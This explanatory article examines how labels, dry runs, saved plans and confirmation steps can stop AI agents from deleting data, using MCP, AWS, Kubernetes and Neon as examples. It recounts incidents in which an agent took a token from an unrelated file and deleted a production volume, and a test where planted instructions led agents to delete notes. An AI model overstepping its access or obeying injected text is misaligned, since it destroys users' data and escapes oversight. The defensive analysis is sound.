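# Plans, dry runs and confirmation tokens for destructive actions by AI agents

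## How an agent comes to delete something, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, together with the code that feeds the results back to it in a loop. Some tools are harmless, such as a web search, but others give the agent access to the databases, servers and storage disks that run a business. Most of those systems have an API (application programming interface), an address to which other programs send requests, and many APIs will delete a database after one valid request. That works for a script that somebody wrote and tested beforehand, but an agent composes its requests as it goes and sometimes requests a deletion that nobody asked for.

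Plans, dry runs and confirmation tokens split a delete request into two calls. The first call returns a preview, a plan or a challenge and deletes nothing. Only the second call, which needs approval, removes the data. How much this adds depends on which programs the request passes through and what information each of them has.

### From the model's output to the API

Suppose a developer tells an agent to remove the test databases that the team no longer uses. The client, the program that runs the agent, sends the model that sentence along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model only produces text, so it cannot access a database directly. When the text takes the form of a tool call, the client passes it to the tool server, the program that offers the tools and carries out the calls.

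Client and tool server need a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for that purpose, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, as Granados (2026) recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Leaving out some metadata, an MCP request to delete one of the test databases could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_database",
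    "arguments": { "database_id": "db-7f3a" }
  }
}
```

The tool server checks the arguments, adds its credential for the hosting provider, and sends its own request to the provider's API. The API deletes the database and reports success. The server returns the reply to the client, which adds it to the conversation, and the model generates its next step from there. Nothing in the message records why the database should be deleted or whether the developer meant this one.

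Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes the "host", the application that deals with the user and keeps the conversation, from the "client", a connector inside the host that serves a single server. One word for both is enough for following a deletion.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol has no sessions, and every request is independent of the others, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For a second call to refer back to a first, the first reply has to contain a value that the second call can pass as an argument.

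An agent can also bypass MCP. Coding agents commonly have a tool that runs shell commands (typed operating system commands), and a shell command can send a request directly to an API. Any safety rules in a tool server then don't apply to that request.

### What makes an operation destructive

A destructive operation is a call that removes or overwrites something that is hard to restore. The verb in a tool's name is a poor guide to whether a call is destructive. An "update" that overwrites a customer list with blanks does as much harm as deleting the list, while deleting a temporary file does none.

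An agent can choose the right operation but apply it to the wrong target. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation with a wrong record of what was live and what was safe to delete. As a result, a clean-up meant to remove duplicates deleted the production network, the services and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from support staff at AWS, his cloud provider. He wrote afterwards that he had relied too heavily on the agent by letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish.

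Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on what somebody prepared in advance. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that the loss of a production server may be permanent if no snapshot or backup exists. With a recent snapshot, recovery takes an afternoon. His other example is an email that the wrong person has already read. That can't be undone either, but it falls outside the definition because it removes nothing.

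The same call on the same database can therefore be destructive before a backup runs and only a nuisance afterward. The call's verb and arguments don't show whether the backup has run.

### Three places for a stop

A stop can be placed in the model's instructions, in the client, or on the server side. The first two are easy to confuse because developers call both "a prompt".

An instruction is text given to the model, such as "ask before deleting", either in the system prompt (the text that the client places before the conversation) or in a file of project rules. It makes a reckless tool call less likely, but the model may not follow it. A confirmation prompt is a yes/no question that the client shows a person before a tool call runs. It is ordinary code that blocks the call until the person answers. A developer who says they "added a prompt for deletes" could mean either.

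Instructions have the advantage of applying whether the agent acts through a tool server or the shell. The model also has the whole conversation, so it can compare its next step with the user's words. But its information about the target comes only from what it has read and from earlier tool results. If it has mistaken a production disk for a test disk, it will apply a good instruction to the wrong facts.

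The client has the exact tool name and arguments before anything happens. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny tool calls, and that clients show the inputs to the user before sending them. Both are "should" clauses rather than requirements, and the page leaves the form of user interaction open, so a client can follow the protocol without ever asking the user to confirm a call. A client that does ask can display the identifier "db-7f3a", but must make a further call to find out what db-7f3a contains.

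That knowledge is available on the server side, where a hosting provider's systems can look up which service uses a database, whether it belongs to production, and when the last backup ran. They can refuse the call, delay it or return a preview. Under MCP, a tool server can also return an "input required" result, after which the client asks the user for an answer and sends the call again.

Such rules can go in the tool server or in the API behind it. A rule in the tool server covers only the calls that pass through it, while one in the API covers everyone with a credential, including an agent that sends its own requests from a shell.

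The server side does not have access to the full conversation between the user and the agent. This is a design principle of the Model Context Protocol, in which the host keeps the full history and servers receive only the context they need. A tool server therefore cannot independently check that the user asked for the deletion. An API also cannot determine from a valid credential alone whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request, which is a serious problem when it matters who must approve the deletion.

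### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

On Friday, April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, published a long account the next day.

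According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set about fixing this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the company's hosting provider, Railway. For that it needed an API token. (An API token is a secret string that stands in for a login, and has nothing to do with a confirmation token.) The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says that he had no idea it could do anything else. The agent then sent one request from the shell, with the token attached and this as its content:

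`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

A "mutation" in the query language of Railway's API is a request that changes something. To delete the volume, the API required a valid token and the volume's identifier. It did not require anyone to type the volume's name, warn about production data, or check which environment the agent was working in. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

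Railway does not dispute this. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a valid login and a named operation had always been enough, and that customers' deployment scripts rely on it. More awkwardly for the company, he also reports that a person who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once.

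The backups seemed to have gone too. Crane blames Railway's practice of storing volume backups in the volume itself, and says that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had cascaded in a way that made the backups look unavailable. The outcome supports his claim that the data survived. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the data was restored 30 minutes after he and Crane made contact. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer on whether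 recovery was possible, and several small businesses had to do two days of emergency work.

One of the three possible stops, the agent's instructions, was in place but did not prevent the deletion. Crane published the agent's later explanation, in which it listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. That caution is justified, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, and it is not a log of what led to the call. The only rule about destructive actions that the explanation quotes forbids destructive *git* commands (commands to the program that tracks versions of source code) unless the user explicitly requests them. Deleting a disk through a web API is not a git command, so the rule as worded did not apply, although most engineers would have extended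 it to cover the deletion. Crane says that the project also had its own safety rules, and he concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". That seems right whether the model ignored the rule or the rule had a gap.

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether Cursor showed a confirmation prompt before it ran the shell command. If it did, the prompt would have included the word "volumeDelete", which ought to make anyone hesitate during a staging task. The identifier next to that word would not have shown that the disk held production data.

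On the server side, Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about token permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace, or to one project and one environment within it. He says this token had the broadest scope partly because Railway's token-creation flow did not make the choice obvious. Both can be partly right. A token limited to staging could not have reached a production disk. But the workspace and project tokens on his list limit where a token works, not which operations it allows, so none of them can be restricted to managing domains. His fourth option, a login scheme for third-party apps, does offer finer permissions.

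Railway then made volume deletions over the API reversible for 48 hours, as in the dashboard, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays the deletion of backups and will review how it presents token scopes. Crane had demanded a confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent", for example by text message or email, but neither Railway text announces one for the API, where deletion remains a single call.

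The delay would have been enough in this accident, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. But a deletion made on Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon if nobody notices it before then.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server to people who work with agents, because it uses short-lived tokens, keeps none of them on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. The two token measures would help against stray credentials, but he overstates the third when he says that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS agent called the API directly, and a list of approved tools does not stop an agent that has a shell and an old token in a file from doing the same.

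### Four changes to the request

An undo window works where the provider can keep the old data for a while. If it can't, or if two days is too short, the remaining option is to change what has to happen before the call runs, and four designs do this. MCP's hint fields provide a version of the first. Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure as described in text files, is the main example of the third.

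| Design | What it adds to the delete request |
|---|---|
| Label | A mark in the tool's description that it may destroy data, which the client can use to decide whether to ask; the request remains a single call |
| Dry run | A call that reports what the deletion would remove, without lasting effect |
| Saved plan | A stored list of exact changes, which a later call carries out as it stands |
| Confirmation token | A value that the first call issues and the second call must present before the deletion runs |

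## Labels that mark a tool as destructive

A label is the cheapest of the four designs because neither the delete request nor the API behind it has to change. Before an agent can use a tool server, the client asks the server for a list of its tools. Next to each tool's name and schema, the server can send a few fields that describe how the tool behaves, which MCP calls annotations. The entry for a database tool could look like this:

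```json
{
  "name": "delete_database",
  "description": "Delete a database and everything in it",
  "inputSchema": { "...": "..." },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

### The four hints and their defaults

MCP has had these fields since its revision of March 26, 2025. All are optional, and each has a default for when the server's author leaves it out. The client behaviour for "true" in this table comes from the Model Context Protocol blog post *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), and the behaviour for "false" follows from the definitions.

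| Hint | Default | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool only reads, so the client can skip the confirmation prompt | The tool may change something, and `destructiveHint` applies |
| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool may delete or overwrite, so the client can warn the user first | The tool only adds things, so the client has less reason to ask |
| `idempotentHint` | false | A repeated call has no further effect, so the client can retry after a failure | A retry may do the same thing twice |
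| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool reaches outside systems, so the client can check its output for untrusted text | The tool works in a closed domain, such as a local store |

A delete tool can be both idempotent and destructive. Deleting the same database a second time has no further effect, so a retry is safe, but the first call still destroys the data.

A tool with no labels counts as one that may change things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The protocol's designers made the labels optional to keep servers easy to write, and the pessimistic defaults limit the damage when an author forgets them. Nuri (2025) points out in the guide *MCP Tool Annotations*, updated in October 2026, that a missing label never makes a tool look safer to a client that follows the defaults. The user only gets more confirmation prompts than necessary.

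Setting `destructiveHint: true` therefore makes no difference in a client that follows the defaults, since true is already the default. Only values that mark a tool as safer have an effect, which is to exempt the tool from a confirmation prompt. This fits the blog's advice to server authors, which is to mark read-only tools as read-only, additive ones as non-destructive, and closed-domain ones as closed.

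### What use is a hint that nobody can trust?

An exemption is useful only if the label it relies on is accurate, and the server's author sets that label. A malicious or careless author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and nothing in the protocol prevents it.

When the original proposal for tool annotations was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it knew was untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

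A client that ignores the labels falls back on the defaults and asks the user to confirm, which makes Hosmer's rule safer than it may sound. Spahr-Summers's doubt applies mainly to reassuring values such as `readOnlyHint: true`, because a false one removes a prompt that the user needed. A false `destructiveHint: true` only adds one unnecessary click.

As a compromise, the specification calls every field a hint and says clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give them, based on what it knows about the server. According to the blog, most clients treat any installed server as trusted, so a user who installs a server for its features also causes the client to trust its labels, probably without realizing it.

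The blog also distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and should still be useful when some servers get it wrong, whereas a contract is a promise that some part of the system enforces. If a proposed label is worthless unless it is true, the blog advises making it a contract, enforced in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

Kubernetes is software for running applications across many machines. The Kubernetes MCP Server, which Nuri works on, gives its tools ordinary hints, but an operator can also switch on a read-only mode in which the server offers only the tools marked read-only. In Nuri's test, this left 15 of 23 tools. A milder setting hid the six destructive tools and left 17. An agent can't call a hidden tool through that server, even if the client ignores the hints.

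Nuri warns that even this is not a sandbox. One of the server's read-only tools returns the cluster's credentials, and an agent with a shell can use them to make any change they permit. The PocketOS case had the same gap, but here the agent gets the credential from a tool correctly labeled read-only.

### Three awkward tools

Some tools are hard to label even for an honest author. A tool that runs any SQL, the standard language for database queries, can count the customers or delete the customer table, depending on the query it is given. The Model Context Protocol specification includes such a tool, `execute_sql`, in an example of an unrelated feature and gives it no annotations, so it counts as destructive by default. That default is right for a query that deletes data, but a client that follows it will also ask for confirmation before every harmless count.

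StackOne, which sells connectors between agents and business software, sets the labels by rule. According to its *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), each tool has one or more declared effects: read, write, delete, search or execute. The destructive hint is true if any of them is "delete". The rule does not mark `run_query`, an example in the announcement, as destructive because its only declared effect is "execute", although a query can delete data. If the server sends the hint as false instead of leaving it out, it labels a tool that may be able to empty a database as non-destructive. StackOne lets developers set the hints by hand for such cases, but its example of an override declares `run_query` idempotent, which is wrong for any query that adds a row.

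The second awkward tool is an update that overwrites existing data. It should carry `destructiveHint: true`, because the documentation of Model Context Protocol's C# software kit reserves `destructiveHint: false` for tools that make only additive updates. StackOne's rule labels tools that declare "write" as non-destructive. That suits its example, a tool that creates a ticket, but a tool that edits an existing ticket would presumably declare "write" too and get the wrong label.

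Some tools are destructive only when called with a particular argument. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a formal proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub to change MCP, gives the example of a `manage_files` tool whose "action" argument can be a read or a deletion. The label has to describe the worst case, so the tool is marked destructive and the user has to confirm even a file read. Morrow adds that language models may avoid a tool labelled destructive, even when they only need it to read.

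Nuri recommends splitting such a tool in two, one read-only and one not. That works well for `manage_files`. It is harder with SQL, because no simple argument separates safe queries from dangerous ones. A server could offer a second query tool that logs in to the database with read-only permissions. The read-only label would then be dependable, because the database would reject any writes from that tool.

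### A fixed label and a particular call

Splitting a tool does not help when the danger depends on the target. The client receives the labels with the tool list, before the model has composed any arguments, and may reuse that list, for five minutes in the specification's example. `delete_database` therefore has the same label whether it deletes an abandoned test database or the live customer database, and whether or not the database has been backed up.

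A label would have been little use in the PocketOS deletion for the same reason. A tool that deletes volumes should be labelled `destructiveHint: true` for every volume, including those that developers throw away daily, so the label could not have shown that this one held production data. The agent also sent its request from the shell, so there was no tool entry for a client to read.

### How many servers set the hints

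The question has become more pressing because agents now change things as well as look them up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) cites Stein's count of 177,436 tools in public server repositories. Tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

The largest count of labels is in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), which collected tool lists from every reachable remote server in the official MCP registry in July 2026. Of the 98,291 tools listed, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints. The share falls to 52.8% without one publisher, which supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in every field for all of them.

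Servers set the destructive hint on 65.8% of the tools, but usually on tools that they also mark as read-only, where the hint has no meaning. Only 12.9% of the tools carry a destructive hint that applies, and servers use it to mark only 3.1% of the tools as possibly destructive. These two figures hardly change when the dominant publisher is excluded.

Servers that users install on their own machines do somewhat worse. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) drew 400 of them at random and got 195 to start. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers the figure was 41.5%, so a survey of popular servers overstates coverage. Among the randomly drawn servers that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and the other 122 annotated none. This suggests that coverage depends more on whether a server's author uses annotations at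 all than on how dangerous a tool is.

MCP's own maintainers were also slow to add annotations. Their "Everything" server exists to demonstrate the protocol's features, but only one of its 18 tools had annotations until May 2026, when the maintainers merged *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026).

All of these figures include harmless tools, for which a missing label matters less. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, focused on the dangerous ones. They sampled 1,000 repositories from the registry and had language models classify tools from the source code, then had people check 60 of the tools. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step in the server, and that another 20% have only the label. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 43 to 88% and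 6 to 44% respectively. They also define "destructive" more broadly than MCP does, to include sending messages and moving money.

Developers face growing pressure to label their tools. Nuri reports that, as of October 2026, Anthropic's connector directory and OpenAI's plugin review require annotations before they list a server, and that such directories reject servers whose labels don't match their tools. Servers that apply for listing therefore get an outside check on their labels.

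### How far clients honour them

Missing labels would do little harm if every client followed the pessimistic defaults, but most of the clients that Yao and colleagues examined don't. They traced an ordinary tool call through 41 open-source clients and SDKs (software kits for building agents), all with default settings. Thirty-two of them, including all 16 SDKs, have no approval step. Seven ask for approval before ordinary calls, one leaves the decision to a language model, and one, OpenAI's Codex CLI, uses the annotations to decide. The destructive hint made no difference in 39 of the 41, because the seven that ask do so with or without it and the 32 with no approval step don't read it.

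Nuri's survey gives a better impression. Most of the clients he checked act on the hints, above all on `readOnlyHint`:

| Client | What it does with the hints, according to Nuri |
|---|---|
| Claude | Can skip the prompt for read-only tools and always asks before destructive ones |
| ChatGPT | Treats a tool without `readOnlyHint` as a write action that needs confirmation |
| VS Code | Runs read-only tools without asking and asks for the rest |
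| Codex CLI | Never asks for read-only tools and always asks for destructive ones, by default |
| Goose | In one of its modes, runs read-only tools without asking and lets the model judge tools that lack the hint |

The two accounts are compatible because Nuri includes large commercial products and optional modes, while Yao and colleagues' main figures cover open-source software with its default settings. Goose is in both, and by default it has no approval step. VS Code acts on a label in both accounts, but it is the read-only label. The more pessimistic account is the relevant one for someone who builds an agent with an SDK.

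Yao and colleagues also tested the label on its own. They connected agents built with four SDKs to a small test server whose delete tool had a destructive label and no other protection. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. Four of the five inexpensive models tested followed the planted instruction at least some of the time. They attempted the second deletion 180 times, and every attempt succeeded. The label had no effect because none of the four SDKs requires confirmation by default.

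The defaults would help a great deal if clients followed them. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 clients that are applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool runs without any enforced human approval. That share would drop to 5.4% if every client asked for approval unless a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. But users would be interrupted more often. For tools that looked destructive but turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

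The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that carry a reassuring label, so it is also the closest figure to a measure of the labels' accuracy. It probably overstates the number of clear errors, because the study counts a tool that sends an email as destructive, while the tool's author can argue that it only adds something. But the figure also leaves out destructive tools that the automated search missed. Including them raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients and SDKs.

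### Proposals for labels on a single call

Morrow's SEP-1862 would let a client get labels for a particular call instead of relying on the tool's fixed labels. Before running a tool, the client would send the server a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and the intended arguments. The server would return the tool's description with labels that fit those arguments. For `manage_files` with a read action, the server would mark the tool as read-only, and the client could skip the confirmation prompt. If a server doesn't support these requests, the client would still use the fixed labels, which describe the worst case.

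The proposal became a draft in February 2026, after it found a sponsor. An interest group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies is now discussing it and related ideas, such as labels for sensitive data. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists labels that change between calls as an open question and limits the group to making recommendations. According to Nuri, no proposal for new annotations had gone beyond the draft stage by October, and the July revision of MCP had kept the old fields and defaults. Model Context Protocol's release plan schedules the next version for March 30, 2027. An older proposal needs the backing of a working group or the core maintainers before its next formal review, so labels that change between calls are at least several months away and may not come at all.

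Labels set for each call would mainly reduce unnecessary prompts. The client would still have to trust the server, as it does with a fixed label. Even accurate labels would not distinguish deleting the test database from deleting the live one, because both are destructive by MCP's definition and the server would return `destructiveHint: true` for each. To tell them apart, the user needs a preview of what the call would remove.

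## Dry runs and what they leave out

Developers usually call such a preview a dry run. They also use the term for much weaker checks, so an agent that reports "the dry run passed" may have tested almost nothing.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete the unused volumes in a cloud account. The agent lists the volumes, finds three that no server is using, and plans to delete all three. Two are left over from testing. The third holds the live customer database and is unattached only because an engineer detached it that morning to move it to a bigger server.

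### A check of permissions

Amazon EC2, the part of AWS that rents out virtual servers and disks, accepts a `DryRun` parameter with most of its API calls. According to AWS's *dryRun*, the parameter checks whether the caller has the required permissions "without actually making the request". The reply is always an error. Its code is `DryRunOperation` if the caller has the permissions and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. For the first disk, the agent would run:

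`aws ec2 delete-volume --volume-id vol-01 --dry-run`

The agent's credential allows it to delete volumes, so the dry run returns `DryRunOperation` for all three disks. This result is correct, but it is unrelated to the agent's mistake.

A permission check is still useful because it catches a missing permission before a script deletes half its targets and stops. It can also reveal that a credential is too powerful. If Railway had offered such a check, Crane could have learned that his token for managing web domains also had permission to delete a production disk.

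A successful dry run returns the error `DryRunOperation`, which a model could mistake for a failure. The obvious next step would be to retry the command without `--dry-run`.

Some AWS services check a little more. AWS's *Testing permissions* explains that in KMS, which manages encryption keys, `DryRun` also verifies that the caller has specified the parameters correctly. Kinesis Data Streams, a service for moving live data, added a `DryRun` parameter on September 1, 2026, and Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026) describes a test of its permission and parameter checks. These checks catch malformed requests, but they don't detect that a correctly written request names the wrong disk.

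### A full check that stops before saving

In Kubernetes, every change goes through a central API server. When a request carries `?dryRun=All`, the server runs every usual stage except the last, which saves the result. It checks authorization, merges a partial update with the existing object, fills in defaults and validates the outcome. It then returns the object it would have saved, or the error the real request would have caused. Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run writes nothing to storage and has no other side effects.

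In one of those stages, admission, a series of controllers can change or reject the request. Some are built into the API server. Others are webhooks, separate web services that the server calls for a decision. A company could write a webhook that rejects requests to delete anything labelled as production. If the third disk in the example carried that label, the dry run would fail for the same reason as the real deletion, and the agent would find out before attempting it. This works only if someone has already written the rule and labelled the disk.

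Webhooks can also cause side effects during a dry run, because some of them change data elsewhere while they process a request. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* therefore requires each webhook to declare its behaviour in a `sideEffects` field. `None` means that calling the webhook has no side effects, and `NoneOnDryRun` means that it may have some but suppresses them when the request is marked as a dry run. If a webhook has declared neither, the API server does not call it and the dry run fails.

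Webhook authors write this declaration themselves, just as MCP server authors write their own hints, and a careless author can get it wrong. If the declaration is missing, Kubernetes refuses the dry-run request, which is stricter than most MCP clients are. As a result, one old webhook without a declaration can leave the user with no preview.

Some values in a dry run's reply also differ from those in the real result. Kubernetes generates names, unique identifiers, timestamps and some network addresses again for each request, so an agent should not copy them from a dry run into its next call.

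A dry run leaves out more when the request is a deletion. When a client deletes an object, the API server first records a deletion time. Other programs may then have clean-up work to do, and the server removes the object only after they finish. A dry run never saves the deletion time, so this work does not start and the reply can't include its effects. If one of those programs would delete the cloud disk behind the object, the preview won't show that.

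Kubernetes also has an experimental option, off by default, that forces the removal of corrupt objects. It skips the clean-up and can break the cluster. A request that uses it must leave the `dryRun` field unset, so this kind of deletion has no dry run.

Users of `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool, also have to choose the right mode. The design document *KEP-576* (2018) distinguishes `--dry-run=server`, which runs the full check, from `--dry-run=client`, which only prints the object that `kubectl` would send, so the agent just sees its own request again.

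Kubernetes requires the same authorization for a dry run as for the real request, so a credential that lets an agent preview a deletion also lets it carry out the deletion. One workaround is to keep the credential in a tool server that offers the agent only the preview.

### A list of differences

A Kubernetes dry run returns the object as it would be after the change, and the reader has to work out what is new. `kubectl diff` shows the differences by comparing the live object with the result of a server-side dry run. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) introduced the two features together. Terraform's plan command also lists differences.

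For the three disks, a tool server could look up some facts about each one and return this:

| Volume | Change | Name | Last write | Latest backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vol-01 | delete | test-import | 5 months ago | none |
| vol-02 | delete | load-test-2 | 7 weeks ago | 6 weeks ago |
| vol-03 | delete | customers-prod | today, 08:52 | 9 days ago |

A developer who reads the third row will stop the deletion. The agent might too, since a write from this morning conflicts with its assumption that a disk without a server is unused.

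A strict list of differences needs only the first two columns, and those would not have helped, because "Delete vol-03" is as opaque as the identifier in the PocketOS request. The name, the last write and the backup reveal the mistake, but they are in the table only because the developer who wrote this imaginary tool server thought to look them up.

A comparison also shows only the kinds of difference it checks for. Neon, a company that hosts Postgres databases, has an MCP server with a tool named `compare_database_schema`. It compares the structure of two branches, which are Neon's copies of a database, and lists differences in things such as tables, columns and indexes. A command that deletes every row in the customer table leaves the structure unchanged, so the tool would report no differences.

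### A rehearsal on a copy

Neon's branches also let an agent test a change before applying it to the main database. Neon's *Changelog* dates the two tools that do this to December 2024. When the agent calls `prepare_database_migration`, the server creates a temporary branch and runs the SQL there. The agent can then query the branch to check the result. The second tool, `complete_database_migration`, applies the change to the main branch and deletes the temporary one.

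Because the branch contains real data, a rehearsal finds errors that the other dry runs miss. Suppose the change adds a rule that no two users may have the same email address. The SQL is valid and the agent has permission to run it, but it fails on the branch if two existing users share an address.

However, the copy doesn't include the website that uses the database, so dropping a column can succeed on the branch and still break a page that reads that column. The branch also has no live traffic, so the rehearsal can't show whether the change would delay customers' requests.

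Rehearsing a plain deletion on a copy proves very little. Deleting a copy of customers-prod works as well as deleting a copy of test-import, so an agent that only looks for errors would count both as successes. Somebody still has to judge whether the result is what the user wanted.

Neon's own walkthroughs differ on who decides whether to apply a migration to production. In one, Claude Code tests a new column on the temporary branch and then asks the user whether to apply it to production. The user answers "yeah do it". In the other, an agent in Cline, another coding tool, inspects the branch, decides that the migration looks good and goes straight on to the second call, which applies it to production. The only remaining check is Cline's own notice that it is about to use a tool.

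The requirement to ask for confirmation is only an instruction to the model in the tool descriptions. The copy of those descriptions in RNWY's *Neon*, an entry in a catalogue of MCP servers, also forbids the model to include SQL or other technical details when it asks for approval. This suits users who can't read SQL, and Neon's README advertises the server to non-developers. But it also hides the SQL from developers who could have spotted a bad statement.

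The same README advises against using the server in production, which fits poorly with two walkthroughs that end by changing the production branch.

### Why a dry run commits nobody

Even a perfect dry run describes only one request at one moment. The real call is a separate request, and EC2 doesn't link it to the dry run. The agent can do a dry run of deleting vol-01 and then delete vol-03, or skip the dry run altogether.

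According to Neon's *CLAUDE.md*, a file of guidance for coding agents, the server keeps no record of a migration between the two tool calls. It returns the SQL and the branch identifiers to the model, which has to pass them back in the second call. The tool description specifies "the exact SQL from prepare step", but if the model changes a line, the server has no stored copy to compare it with and runs the new version on the main branch.

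The state can change between the dry run and the real run even if the arguments don't. Neon describes the second step as merging the changes from the temporary branch, but the tool description shows that the server runs the SQL again on the main branch. Suppose the SQL drops a table, `old_logs`, that was empty during the dry run. If a colleague has since written to it, the second run destroys data that wasn't in the preview.

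The disk example has the same weakness. The developer reads the table, strikes out vol-03 and approves deleting the other two. Ten minutes later, a colleague restores a backup onto vol-02 because it seems to be free. The agent then deletes the two volumes the developer approved, including the restored data on vol-02.

Kubernetes has a partial remedy for this. Every object has a version, and a client that replaces an object has to send the version it last read. If the object has changed since, the API server rejects the request with a conflict error. For partial updates, sending the version is optional. The version check protects against a change to that one object, but it does not stop an agent from sending different arguments from those in the dry run.

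### Optional or by default

On AWS, the caller has to request a dry run. AWS's *dry run*, which documents one such parameter, gives its default as false, so an agent that omits the argument makes the real call. Kubernetes also makes the real call by default. `?dryRun=All` requests a dry run there, but `?dryRun` without a value allows side effects. A model that writes its own requests could easily leave out the value, and the server would carry out the deletion.

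Neon's migration tools make a trial run the default. The first call always runs on a temporary branch, so an agent that stops there, even by mistake, leaves the migration unfinished and the main database unchanged.

That protection covers only the migration tools and a similar pair for speeding up slow queries, which also starts on a temporary branch. The same server offers `run_sql`, which can drop a table on the main branch in one call, and `delete_project`, which needs only the project's identifier. An agent can therefore bypass the slower two-step process. A user can prevent this by connecting in read-only mode, but that also removes both pairs of two-step tools.

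### Approval after a provisional run

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that makes the provisional run compulsory. Caper runs every shell command a coding agent proposes before approval, then shows the observed effects to a second language model. If that model approves the command, Caper keeps the result. Because the command isn't run again, the arguments and the state can't change between preview and execution.

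This works because the agent's project sits inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files, processes and memory limits. Before each command, Caper takes a snapshot of the container. It then runs the command with the network off and records the operating system calls the command makes. The agent can't see the output until the approver decides. If the approver blocks the command, Caper discards the changed container, starts a new one from the snapshot, gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way.

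The raw record of a command typically runs to 62.5 kilobytes, most of it routine. Caper condenses this into an effects report with a median size of 0.9 kilobytes. The report contains:

- files that the command created, changed or deleted, with the changed lines for small text files;
- attempted network connections, with their destination and the program that made them;
- output that the user would see, with the files that the same program had read beforehand;
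- reads of passwords, private keys and similar secrets, without their values;
- whether the command finished, and how much of the record the report leaves out.

The approver, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in the main tests, also receives the user's task, the conversation so far and the command itself. It must consider separately whether the effects fall within the task, whether the command touches secrets or security controls, what the command does immediately, what it sets up for later, and how uncertain the evidence is. The approver must also ignore instructions inside the evidence and must not treat the absence of a visible effect as proof of safety. It answers "allow" or "block" with a confidence score and a short reason.

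In one test, the user asks for a database migration with the command `make migrate`. The script behind that command also drops three tables. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which evaluates commands based on the conversation rather than their effects, allows it. Caper's report shows the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocks the command. The agent then backs up the database and runs only the migration script, which leaves the tables intact.

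Wu and colleagues used two test sets. SABER has 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request can lead to harm because of planted instructions, the agent's own mistakes, or a project state that makes the request dangerous. YoloFS-Ext, which they extended from earlier work, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always an error.

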